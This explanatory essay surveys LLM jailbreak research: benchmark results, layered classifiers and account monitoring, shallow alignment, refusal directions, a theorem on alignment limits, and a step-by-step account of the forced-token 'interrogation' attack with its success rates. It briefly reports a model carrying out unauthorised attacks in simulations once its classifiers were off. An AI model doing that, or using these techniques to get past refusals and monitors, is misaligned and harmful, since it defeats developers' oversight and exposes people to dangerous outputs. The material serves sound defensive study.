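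A larger limitation is that all the attacks were static, meaning the researchers fixed each one in advance and did not change it in response to the model's replies. They left out methods that adapt to the target, such as GCG, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The launch statement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

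The effort needed to find a jailbreak also doesn't measure how much harm it makes possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale to help assess this. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale rates a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The added capability limits the overall rating, so a reliable jailbreak that is easy to find still rates low if other tools already offer the same help. The Forum advises against relying on the scale until the draft has been revised.

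### Why experts still succeed

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that its team had jailbroken every model it had tested in two years, although some safeguards had come to need more time, effort and expertise to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same work, Davies also reports a 100% success rate and says dedicated engineering has made the attacks much harder.

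These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros because an expert can read a refusal, change the approach and try again, whereas FAR.AI used fixed prompts. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Still, a low success rate for single-message attacks is poor evidence of how well a model will resist a persistent attacker.

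The definitions differ as well. Davies uses "universal jailbreak" for a method that consistently extracts accurate harmful information over the many interactions a harmful project would need. FAR.AI instead measures the share of requests on a fixed list for which one attack works. A jailbreak could therefore be universal under either definition without being universal under the other.

Results also depend on when a model is tested. AISI passes its findings to the companies, which then improve their defences, while FAR.AI tested models already on the market. Claude Fable 5 had changed only two weeks before FAR.AI tested it. According to the security company F5, Anthropic withdrew the model in June, after the discovery of a jailbreak, to comply with US government controls that lasted 18 days. F5 also says Anthropic considered the jailbreak too narrow to justify a recall. The model returned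 on 1 July with a new classifier meant to detect attempts to find or exploit software flaws. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the original technique in more than 99% of tests. The classifier also sends the prompts it catches to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the cyber replies that FAR.AI recorded for Claude Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8.

### Classifiers around the model

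Timm and colleagues link the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent several layers of protection that July.

A safeguard classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. To train its classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate many examples of each. In the original system, one classifier checks the user's message, another checks the reply as the main model produces it, and either can stop the exchange.

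Later systems also use the main model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. A simple detector of this kind, called a linear probe, calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Timm and colleagues suggest that probes can be harder to fool than filters that read only text, because a disguised request may still produce recognisable activity once the model has worked out what it means.

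Several imperfect layers can work well together. Suppose an attack gets past the main model's refusals 30% of the time, and each of two classifiers misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If these failures are independent, 0.3% of attempts succeed (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same disguises work against every layer, up to 10% could succeed. Developers therefore gain most from adding a layer that checks something different, such as the reply instead of the request.

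Much of the protection in the strongest systems comes from these outer layers. AISI notes that getting past a main model's own refusals is much easier than getting past the classifiers around it. FAR.AI tested complete systems through the companies' interfaces, so its zeros don't measure how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would behave without those layers. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers had the cyber classifiers turned off to see what the model would attempt without intervention. It carried out unauthorised attacks in the simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The test involved no jailbreak, and its results describe the model's own conduct, not that of the product customers use. People who download an open-weight model also get it without the outer layers, unless they add their own.

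One of the two main drawbacks of classifiers is false refusals. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the others. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags some legitimate coding requests. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a similar warning when it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

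Using a full language model as a classifier also adds computing costs, because it has to read all the traffic. A company can save money by running a cheap check on everything and sending only suspicious cases to a more expensive reviewer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI similarly screens replies during generation and may pause a high-risk request while a more capable model reviews it. If a cheap check adds 1% to the cost of each request and sends 5% of requests to a reviewer as expensive as the main model, the total extra cost is about 6%, compared with 100% if every request went to the reviewer.

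### Watching many queries at once

People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers, with only one complete success. In February 2026, AISI announced that an automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, had found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5.

The queries cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's. These systems were older than the ones FAR.AI tested, but the gap between these costs and the $14,000 figure shows that prices based on fixed techniques are a poor guide to what an adaptive expert would have to spend. AISI's method mainly required skill. It took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added countermeasures.

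The attack also took 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other, from accounts exempt from bans. AISI expects that an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. It recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries, because a defence that judges each exchange separately lets an attacker keep trying until something works. At the 0.3% success rate from the earlier example, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 6%, provided it can tell which attempts come from the same attacker.

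OpenAI already does some of this by monitoring accounts for patterns of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes the company's view that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse. Such monitoring has to distinguish attackers from security researchers, who may send similar requests for legitimate reasons.

### The newest models

The July results may already be out of date for some companies. F5 Labs (2026) publishes a security index on which higher scores are better, and scores in its July edition ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. In a later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High scores 93.31 and ranks third. F5 Labs and FAR.AI use different methods, so this score doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test, but it suggests that SpaceXAI has improved its safeguards considerably.

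Independent jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 are still scarce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's own evaluations of static and multi-turn jailbreaks. By 17 November, OpenAI had published a system card for the next version, GPT-6.2.

The closest independent evidence comes from Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models privately for AI developers and pays for its public tests itself. In December it launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models did almost as well. The figure for Nvidia's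 open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%.

A model that resists prompt injection well may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. To resist prompt injection, the model has to recognise that an instruction comes from someone other than the user, but in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. The tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. This finding is more relevant to jailbreaks, and it is consistent with AISI's experience that persistent experts eventually get through.

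## Why does a model that refuses still hold the refused answer?

Alignment training makes some answers less likely, but nothing in it specifically removes the knowledge a model gained in pretraining. A model that has learned to refuse arithmetic, for example, can still multiply 17 by 6. Jailbreaks and interrogation both depend on this retained knowledge, and companies put classifiers and monitors around their models partly because the models can usually still produce what they refuse. How easily someone can get a refused answer depends on what the training changed, which researchers have measured in some detail on open models.

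### Alignment a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that alignment training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. They studied two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, each available as a base version, with pretraining only, and an aligned chat version. When they gave the chat versions 330 harmful requests, Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

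To find out where in a reply the two versions differ, the researchers collected a harmful answer to each request from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then went through these answers token by token. At each position, they gave both versions the request and the answer so far, and compared the probabilities for the next token using a measure called KL divergence:

KL = Σᵥ P_aligned(v) × log( P_aligned(v) / P_base(v) )

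The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is 0 when the two versions give every token the same probability. Suppose the model that refuses arithmetic has only two possible first tokens. The base version gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.20 and "The" 0.80, while the aligned version gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is 1.54. A few words into an answer, the base version might give the two most likely tokens 0.55 and 0.45 and the aligned version 0.60 and 0.40, for a divergence of only 0.005.

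Qi and colleagues found that the divergence in both models was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, 2025), where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 further in.

A small change at the start of an answer is enough to make a model look safe, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a base model gives the first token of an answer a probability of 0.8, and the rest a probability of 0.9 given that token. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.72. If alignment training lowers the first token's probability to 0.001 but doesn't change the second probability, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.0009, and ordinary testing would rarely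 find it. But if someone supplies the first token, the model still completes the answer 90% of the time.

The effect also works in reverse. Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had already learned in pretraining that a reply with this opening usually continues as a refusal. Alignment training can therefore prevent most harmful replies just by making a few opening words more likely.

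There are two explanations for why training produces this shortcut. Qi and colleagues point to the training examples. People who write replies for instruction tuning don't naturally write one that starts to help with something harmful and then refuses. Preference training scores replies that the model generates itself, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, few harmful openings are left to penalise. Bach and colleagues argue instead that the training signal gets weaker later in a reply, because the later a token comes, the less of the reply it influences.

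### Training on recovery

Qi and colleagues propose supplying the missing examples, in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They used 256 sets of requests, harmful answers and refusals. Half the time the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed these examples with harmless instructions, paired with the model's own earlier replies, so that its ordinary behaviour would change as little as possible. They couldn't repeat Meta's original alignment training, which isn't public, so they trained the finished Llama 2 7B chat model further.

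| Attack on the 330 requests | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness: in a standard comparison, its replies beat an older OpenAI model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The results are also evidence against a weak training signal being the main cause of shallow alignment, since the remedy changed the training examples but kept the usual penalty.

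*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same recipe on Llama 3 8B. The training cut the success rate of attacks that supply the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer from 68.5% to 0.6%. Longer openings are harder to resist. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training on harmful openings of 500 tokens, five times the longest in Qi and colleagues' recipe. It refused to continue only 47% to 61% of them, depending on the set of requests, though the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%.

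The remedy was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens dropped from about 90% to 10%. The remedy did not protect against one attack that rewrites the request in fluent language. That attack succeeded 94% of the time with the remedy and 92% without it. Zhang and colleagues found that on Llama 2 the remedy worked better against such attacks but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

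Newer training methods suppress unsafe content further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 9.0 with the paper's method and 3.3 with a standard form of preference training. Shallow alignment therefore results from how developers have usually trained models, and better training can reduce it.

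### The gap between refusing and agreeing

Since so much depends on the first token, a natural measure of a model's resistance is how far its logits favour a refusing opening over an agreeing one. If z_refuse and z_agree are the logits of the two tokens, the gap is

Δ = z_refuse − z_agree

Softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, so the total cancels out and the odds depend only on the gap:

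P(refuse) / P(agree) = exp(z_refuse) / exp(z_agree) = exp(Δ)

A gap of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of refusing, and a gap of 1 means about 2.7 to 1. At 0 the two openings are equally likely, and below 0 the agreeing one is more likely. If these were the only possible tokens, the model would agree 0.7% of the time with a gap of 5 and 27% of the time with a gap of 1. The chance of at least one agreeing opening in ten independent tries would be about 6.5% with a gap of 5 and 96% with a gap of 1. An attacker who can reduce the gap without closing it may therefore need only a few more attempts. Raising the temperature to 2 has a similar effect because it halves every logit, so a gap of 5 acts like a gap of 2.5, with odds of about 12 to 1.

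In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) measured the gap on 520 harmful requests for the base and aligned versions of three small models. They listed refusing tokens and agreeing tokens, then compared the highest logit in each list. The odds in the last column follow from the median gap.

| Model | Median gap before alignment | Median gap after alignment | Odds of the refusing token after alignment |
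|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | About 4.5 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | About 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | About 2.7 million to 1 |

Alignment widened the gap on at least 97.5% of the requests for every model. The first token is a sensible place to measure, since 92.1% to 98.8% of the aligned models' replies began with a token on the refusing list when the software always picked the most likely token.

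The enormous odds for Llama and Gemma are less reassuring than they look. They compare one refusing token with one agreeing token, but an answer can begin in many other ways, such as with "The". They also apply only to the request as written, which a jailbreak changes. GCG's search for an agreeing opening, for example, narrows the gap between the two tokens as a side effect. Finally, the gap covers only the first token of the response. If alignment is shallow, we can infer little from it about what the model would do after a few tokens of an answer.

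Comparing models by the size of the gap is also risky. The size depends on which words are on the lists and how each model divides text into tokens, so Li and Liu warn against direct comparisons. Their refusing list includes common words such as "No" and "However", which may be why two of the base models already seemed to lean towards refusal. Later in the paper, they describe the gap as largest in the Qwen family and smallest in Llama, which doesn't match the order in the table. The finding that alignment widens the gap within each model is much better supported than any ranking between models.

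### A direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of refusal in the activations from which a network computes its logits. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model they found a single direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the activations whose strength a single number can express. When they removed this pattern, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, and when they added it, the models began refusing harmless ones too. With the pattern added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

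Removing the direction had almost no effect on the models' knowledge. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of academic subjects without it and 79.9% with it. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 90.8% and 91.2%. The exception was a test of common misconceptions, on which the largest model in each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects the models refuse to discuss. If refusal had worked by damaging or hiding the models' knowledge, their scores on the other tests should have changed much more.

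The direction may also help explain why some jailbreaks work. On a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix reduced the direction's strength to roughly its level for a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length did not. They tested only one suffix on one model, so the explanation may not hold generally.

Refusal is also more complicated than a single direction. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 models without the direction still resisted most harmful requests when the prompt included their standard safety instructions. When Li and Liu removed the direction from two Qwen models, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 0% to 60% in the larger model but only from 2% to 11% in the smaller. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals on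 safety grounds resembled one another more than they did refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Strengthening any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which suggests a shared core. Some components of refusal also remained after the researchers removed a direction.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two further corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. Refusal involves more than one direction, but it is still largely separate from the knowledge it protects.

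Developers could instead try to remove the knowledge through machine unlearning, but Fang and colleagues observe that this often makes models worse at harmless tasks.

### What a theorem guarantees

These experiments don't settle whether better alignment training could make a model safe against every prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, training can't do this unless it removes the unwanted behaviour completely.

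Their proof treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

The weight α is the share of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt, and alignment training makes it small. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The proof then needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
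- The bad source has an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources are distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from the bad source must, on average, shift the logarithm of the odds towards that source by more than some fixed amount β.

The attacker's prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad source. Each one is evidence about which source the text comes from, and the model's predictions shift accordingly. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad source are roughly

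α / (1 − α) × exp(β × n)

If α is one in a million and β is 2, seven sentences multiply the odds by about 1.2 million, and the two sources become about equally likely. The theorem states that for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences

With ε at 0.1, this comes to about 9 sentences. If better training cut α to one in a trillion, it would rise only to about 16, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. Other precautions add length without changing the conclusion. Generating n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds log(n)/β sentences, or about 2.3 for 100 replies in this example. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker needs more text to outweigh them.

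The mixture assumption requires a model to contain a separate bad source that stays bad on every prompt and is easy to tell apart from the rest. Softmax gives every reply some probability, but this doesn't show that such a source exists. Wolf and colleagues can't extract one from a real model, so their experiments used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had trained to express disagreeable attitudes. About three sentences from this copy were enough to start shifting the original model towards the same behaviour, in line with the theory. They present this as evidence that the prompts are practical to produce.

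The theorem is weaker evidence about how hard an attack would be. The researchers could generate the right sentences because they had already trained a model to misbehave, whereas someone attacking a commercial model through its website would have to find them some other way. The formula counts the sentences in a successful prompt but not the effort of finding it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for instance, needed hundreds of thousands of queries. The theorem also covers only the model, so it doesn't apply to a product in which a classifier can block the reply or the company can close the account. Finally, it defines success as bad behaviour, which may be easier to get than a correct answer to a difficult question.

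The theorem gives a prompt length that is enough for an attack to succeed, but a cleverer prompt might be shorter. Wolf and colleagues suggest that preference training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would lower α while raising β. In their tests, β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained one. They leave this suggestion as a conjecture, partly because they tested a stand-in rather than a real component of either model.

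### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhang and colleagues found that, even when alignment is shallow, something in the model still registers that an answer is harmful after the model has begun to give it.

The researchers first needed long harmful answers, which well-aligned models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to misbehave and collected its replies to requests from four standard sets. These replies averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers cut each one off at depths from tens of tokens to 2,500 and gave the fragment to another model as the start of its own reply. They then searched the next 50 tokens that model wrote for refusal phrases.

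Most models continued the harmful text. On one set of requests, 25 tokens of it cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. Keyword matching is a crude way to measure refusal, but differences in wording alone are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

To check what the activations contained at the same points, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. They compared its accuracy at the last token of the reply so far with its accuracy at the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which they inserted partway through the reply. The probe was consistently more accurate at the marker, where it classified over 99.5% of the validation examples correctly. It also detected nearly all of the harmful fragments in the main test, even at 2,500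 tokens, although it was trained on different conversations. On Gemma 2 9B, it wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of the questions in any of seven ordinary test sets, and 0.4% in a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The signal was present even in models that rarely refused. A small DeepSeek model often continued harmful text after the marker, but the probe identified that text almost every time. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on harmful replies, the probe still detected about 90% of cases at a depth of 100 tokens.

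A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. A second experiment, which had no probe, gives better evidence of use. When the researchers inserted the marker and let the model write a few more tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The model could evidently act on the information, but it had not learned to do so that far into an ordinary reply. A developer may therefore be able to build a defence on a signal the model already computes, without teaching it again what counts as harmful.

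The signal is harder to read near the beginning of a reply. Zhang and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless cases overlapped immediately after the prompt and separated as the reply went on. Fang and colleagues used a simpler classifier, attached to a model's final layer and trained on about 11,000 instructions. It separated openly harmful requests from ordinary ones, but when the reply already contained 10 or 20 tokens of a harmful answer, it often classified the case as harmless or uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had trained their detector on replies in progress instead of instructions, so a detector's accuracy depends on its training and on which part of the model it reads.

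## How does interrogation by forced tokens work?

Interrogation exploits shallow alignment by forcing the reply to begin with tokens from the model's own list of possible next tokens, and doing so again whenever the reply turns back to refusal. Five computer scientists at Purdue University introduced the attack in December 2023 in *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023). They compared jailbreaking to delicate questioning and their method to coercive interrogation. (A different Zhang led the work on *Any-Depth Alignment*.) The group published a revised version, *On Large Language Models’ Resilience to Coercive Interrogation*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

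### A secret venue

Suppose a chat model is told to keep a party venue secret, and a guest asks where the party is. The model usually starts its reply with "Sorry". The probability that it starts with "The" is only 0.002, but if it does, the probability that it goes on to name the venue is 0.8.

| First token | Probability of the token | Chance that the reply then names the venue | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
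| Sorry | 0.900 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| I | 0.070 | 0.001 | 0.00007 |
| The | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.0016 |

In ordinary use, the model produces "The" and goes on to disclose the venue in about one in 625 replies, a probability of 0.0016. If an interrogator forces "The", the probability of that token rises from 0.002 to 1, so the probability of disclosure rises to 0.8.

For any first token t, the calculation is

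P(disclosure through t) = P(t | question) × P(disclosure | question, t)

Under ordinary sampling, the chance of disclosure is an average over all possible opening tokens, weighted by how probable each one is. The interrogator ignores those probabilities and looks for the opening most likely to lead to disclosure once it is forced. Shallow alignment offers little protection because it mostly makes such openings less probable.

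One forced token may not be enough. Suppose the guest also asks when the party starts. After naming the venue, the model gives the time with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise apologises for spoiling the secret. Forcing one token then produces both facts with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the interrogator also replaces the first word of each apology with a token that leads the model to give the time with a probability of 0.7, the probability of getting both facts rises to 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.584.

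The interrogator can see how probable each opening is, but not what the model will write after it. To find a useful opening, they have to try many and compare the results.

### The loop

The Purdue researchers automated this search in a program called LINT, short for "LLM interrogation". When the model refuses a question, the program takes the model's 1,000 most probable tokens for the first word of the refusal and has the model generate a sentence starting with each. A separate scoring model rates how well each sentence responds to the question, and the program keeps the best one. The model then generates the rest of the reply. If it starts refusing again, the program deletes the new refusal and everything after it, then repeats the comparison at that point. The program stops when the whole reply complies.

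The 2023 paper described this as an attack on models that expose their logits. In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues point out that the interrogator needs only the ranking of the tokens, because the program never uses their scores.

To choose the best sentence, the researchers used a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. A sentence scores highly if it implies that the speaker is doing what the question asked. A filter for refusing words would wrongly reject "Sorry for the late notice, it's at the boathouse" and accept "Surprises are best when nobody spoils them." A classifier that looks for forbidden content in single sentences would miss "Take the second left after the bridge."

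The program also has to find the intervention point, where the reply turns back to refusal. The researchers define it as the first sentence i for which

- sentences 1 to i − 1, taken together, contain forbidden content, and
- sentences i to the end, taken together, do not.

Suppose the model replies, "The party is at the boathouse. It starts at seven. I promised not to tell anyone, so please ask the host." The intervention point is the third sentence, and the program would keep the first two. This method assumes that a reply switches from answering to refusing only once and doesn't switch back.

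The turn may not look like a refusal. When asked for text encouraging people to feed chocolate to their dogs, the model began to write it, then warned that chocolate is toxic to dogs, without apologising or declining. The researchers first asked the attacked model to mark such turns, but it refused to discuss text that was even partly harmful. It was more cooperative when asked only to classify a passage as toxic or not, so the program requests these classifications in separate conversations and relies on them instead.

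### Results on five open models

The researchers tested five general-purpose open models on 50 harmful requests from a 2023 red-teaming competition, which also supplied 50 example answers to each request. After two automated classifiers flagged a reply as toxic, at least two of the researchers compared it with the example answers and judged whether it was relevant, complete and clear.

The researchers counted success in two ways. In the one-round test, the program produced one final reply to each request. In the five-round test, it produced five replies, without reusing sentences it had chosen in earlier rounds, and the request counted as a success if at least one reply was good.

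| Model | Successes in one round, out of 50 | Successes in five rounds, out of 50 | Average number of forcings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 44 | 47 | 3.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 48 | 49 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 49 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 47 | 50 | 2.4 |

The average success rate was 92% in one round and 98% in five. Most forcings came at the first token of the reply, and later ones were spread fairly evenly. After each forcing, the models kept complying for an average of 74 to 90 tokens.

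The researchers also concluded that refused answers rank fairly high, because the best sentence usually began with one of the top 500 tokens (Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000). But the search on Vicuna and the three Llama models may have stopped at 500 tokens, in which case we can't tell from the results whether better openings ranked lower. For each successful interrogation, the researchers list the lowest-ranked token that the program forced. Of the 198 successes on these four models, about 50 have a lowest rank between 400 and 499, and none goes beyond 499. If the program had really searched 1,000 tokens, we would expect some ranks above 500, as there are for Yi.

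All five models date from 2023, so the success rates are weak evidence about newer ones. Qi and colleagues proposed recovery training, which aims to make a model return to refusal after a harmful opening. This would make interrogation harder.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers removed or replaced each part of the method to find out what it contributed, and repeated the test on Llama 2 70B. The full method succeeded on 47 of 50 requests in one round. When the program could force a token only at the start of the reply, the method succeeded on 26. Replacing the scoring model with a toxicity classifier reduced the number of successes to 34, and replacing it with a filter for refusing words reduced it to 14.

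Repeated forcing clearly helped, but the program may have forced more often than necessary. In the main experiment, only 12 of the 50 successes on Llama 2 70B came after a single forcing, while the restricted version had 26 such successes. The program may have cut off some replies that were already good enough and tried again.

The number of visible tokens mattered even more. With only the top five tokens visible, the program succeeded on 4 of 50 requests on Llama 2 70B, because for most requests none of the five led to an answer. When the researchers also started each reply with a short agreeing prefill, successes rose to 33. The prefill moved the search past the opening words, where refusal is strongest, to a point where useful tokens ranked higher.

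The researchers then tested three OpenAI completion models, which continue whatever text they receive and at the time showed users the five most likely next tokens. Interrogation succeeded on 38 requests with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, with or without the prefill, and on the same number with a dated snapshot of that model. These successes took an average of 4 to 5 forcings and 33 to 38 queries.

The older text-davinci-003 complied with 23 requests without the prefill and 46 with it. The researchers suggest that the lower figure reflects the model's smaller capacity and limited knowledge of harmful subjects. But a prefill cannot supply missing knowledge, so the higher figure is evidence against this explanation. More likely, the five visible tokens too rarely included a useful opening.

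### Checking the headline claims

The abstract reports that interrogation is 92% effective, compared with 62% for jailbreaking, and that interrogation is 10 to 20 times faster. The 92% is an average over five models, but the 62% is the result for GCG on Llama 2 70B alone, so the fairest comparison uses the same model throughout. The researchers also tested GPTFuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters jailbreak prompts written by people.

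| Method on Llama 2 70B | Successes in one round, out of 50 | Successes in five rounds, out of 50 | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 25 | 46 | 1,093 seconds |
| GCG | 31 | 46 | 2,111 seconds |
| Interrogation | 47 | 50 | 229 seconds |
| Interrogation with prefill | 48 | 50 | 198 seconds |
| Interrogation with prefill, top 50 tokens only | 47 | 50 | 139 seconds |

(The published table seems to have the labels "with" and "without" prefill the wrong way round for two of these rows. The order here follows the paper's text and its other results.)

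Interrogation succeeded on 94% of requests in one round, slightly more than the abstract implies, compared with 62% for GCG. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Over five rounds, the lead shrinks to 50 successes against 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few requests.

The claimed speedup is too high. The basic method was 4.8 times faster than GPTFuzzer and 9.2 times faster than GCG. The fastest version was 7.9 and 15.2 times faster, respectively, so the speedups range from about 5 to 15 times. These averages leave out failed attempts. GCG and GPTFuzzer failed more often in one round, so including the time spent on failures might increase the speedups.

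The three methods also need different kinds of access to the model, since GPTFuzzer works with text alone and GCG needs the weights. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct.

One "round" of interrogation also involves many tries. The program compares up to 1,000 sentences at each intervention point, so a typical success on Llama 2 70B involved more than 2,000 candidates. The study doesn't compare this with sampling thousands of ordinary replies, scoring them in the same way and keeping the best, which would be a useful control. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many plain requests succeed within 50 tries on a small Llama 2 model, so part of interrogation's success may come from the number of candidates. The large gain from repeated forcing suggests that this number isn't the whole explanation.

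The researchers also report that the two automated classifiers flagged every final reply as toxic. They say this is partly because the method keeps only text that the attacked model has already classified as toxic. The 92% and 98% figures are more informative because people checked those replies.

Those people were the researchers themselves, because an ethics board would not let them show harmful text to outside volunteers. They mixed the replies from all the methods and hid the labels, but some methods' replies were easy to recognise. GPTFuzzer's, for example, were often long role-play dialogues. The conference's reviewers noted that only four people had taken part and that their judgements might favour their own method. However, the researchers made the test easier for GCG and GPTFuzzer by not requiring their replies to be clear.

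### Is a forced answer evidence of knowledge?

The study describes interrogation as a way to extract hidden knowledge, and its tests of code models seem to support this. Code Llama 13B Instruct, a version of Llama 2 trained further on programming, complied with 28 of 50 harmful requests within one round and 43 within five. A version specialised in Python complied with only 1 and 2, because it kept repeating itself. A setting that discourages repetition raised its totals to 30 and 37. The researchers conclude that training on code left much of the original model's harmful knowledge in place.

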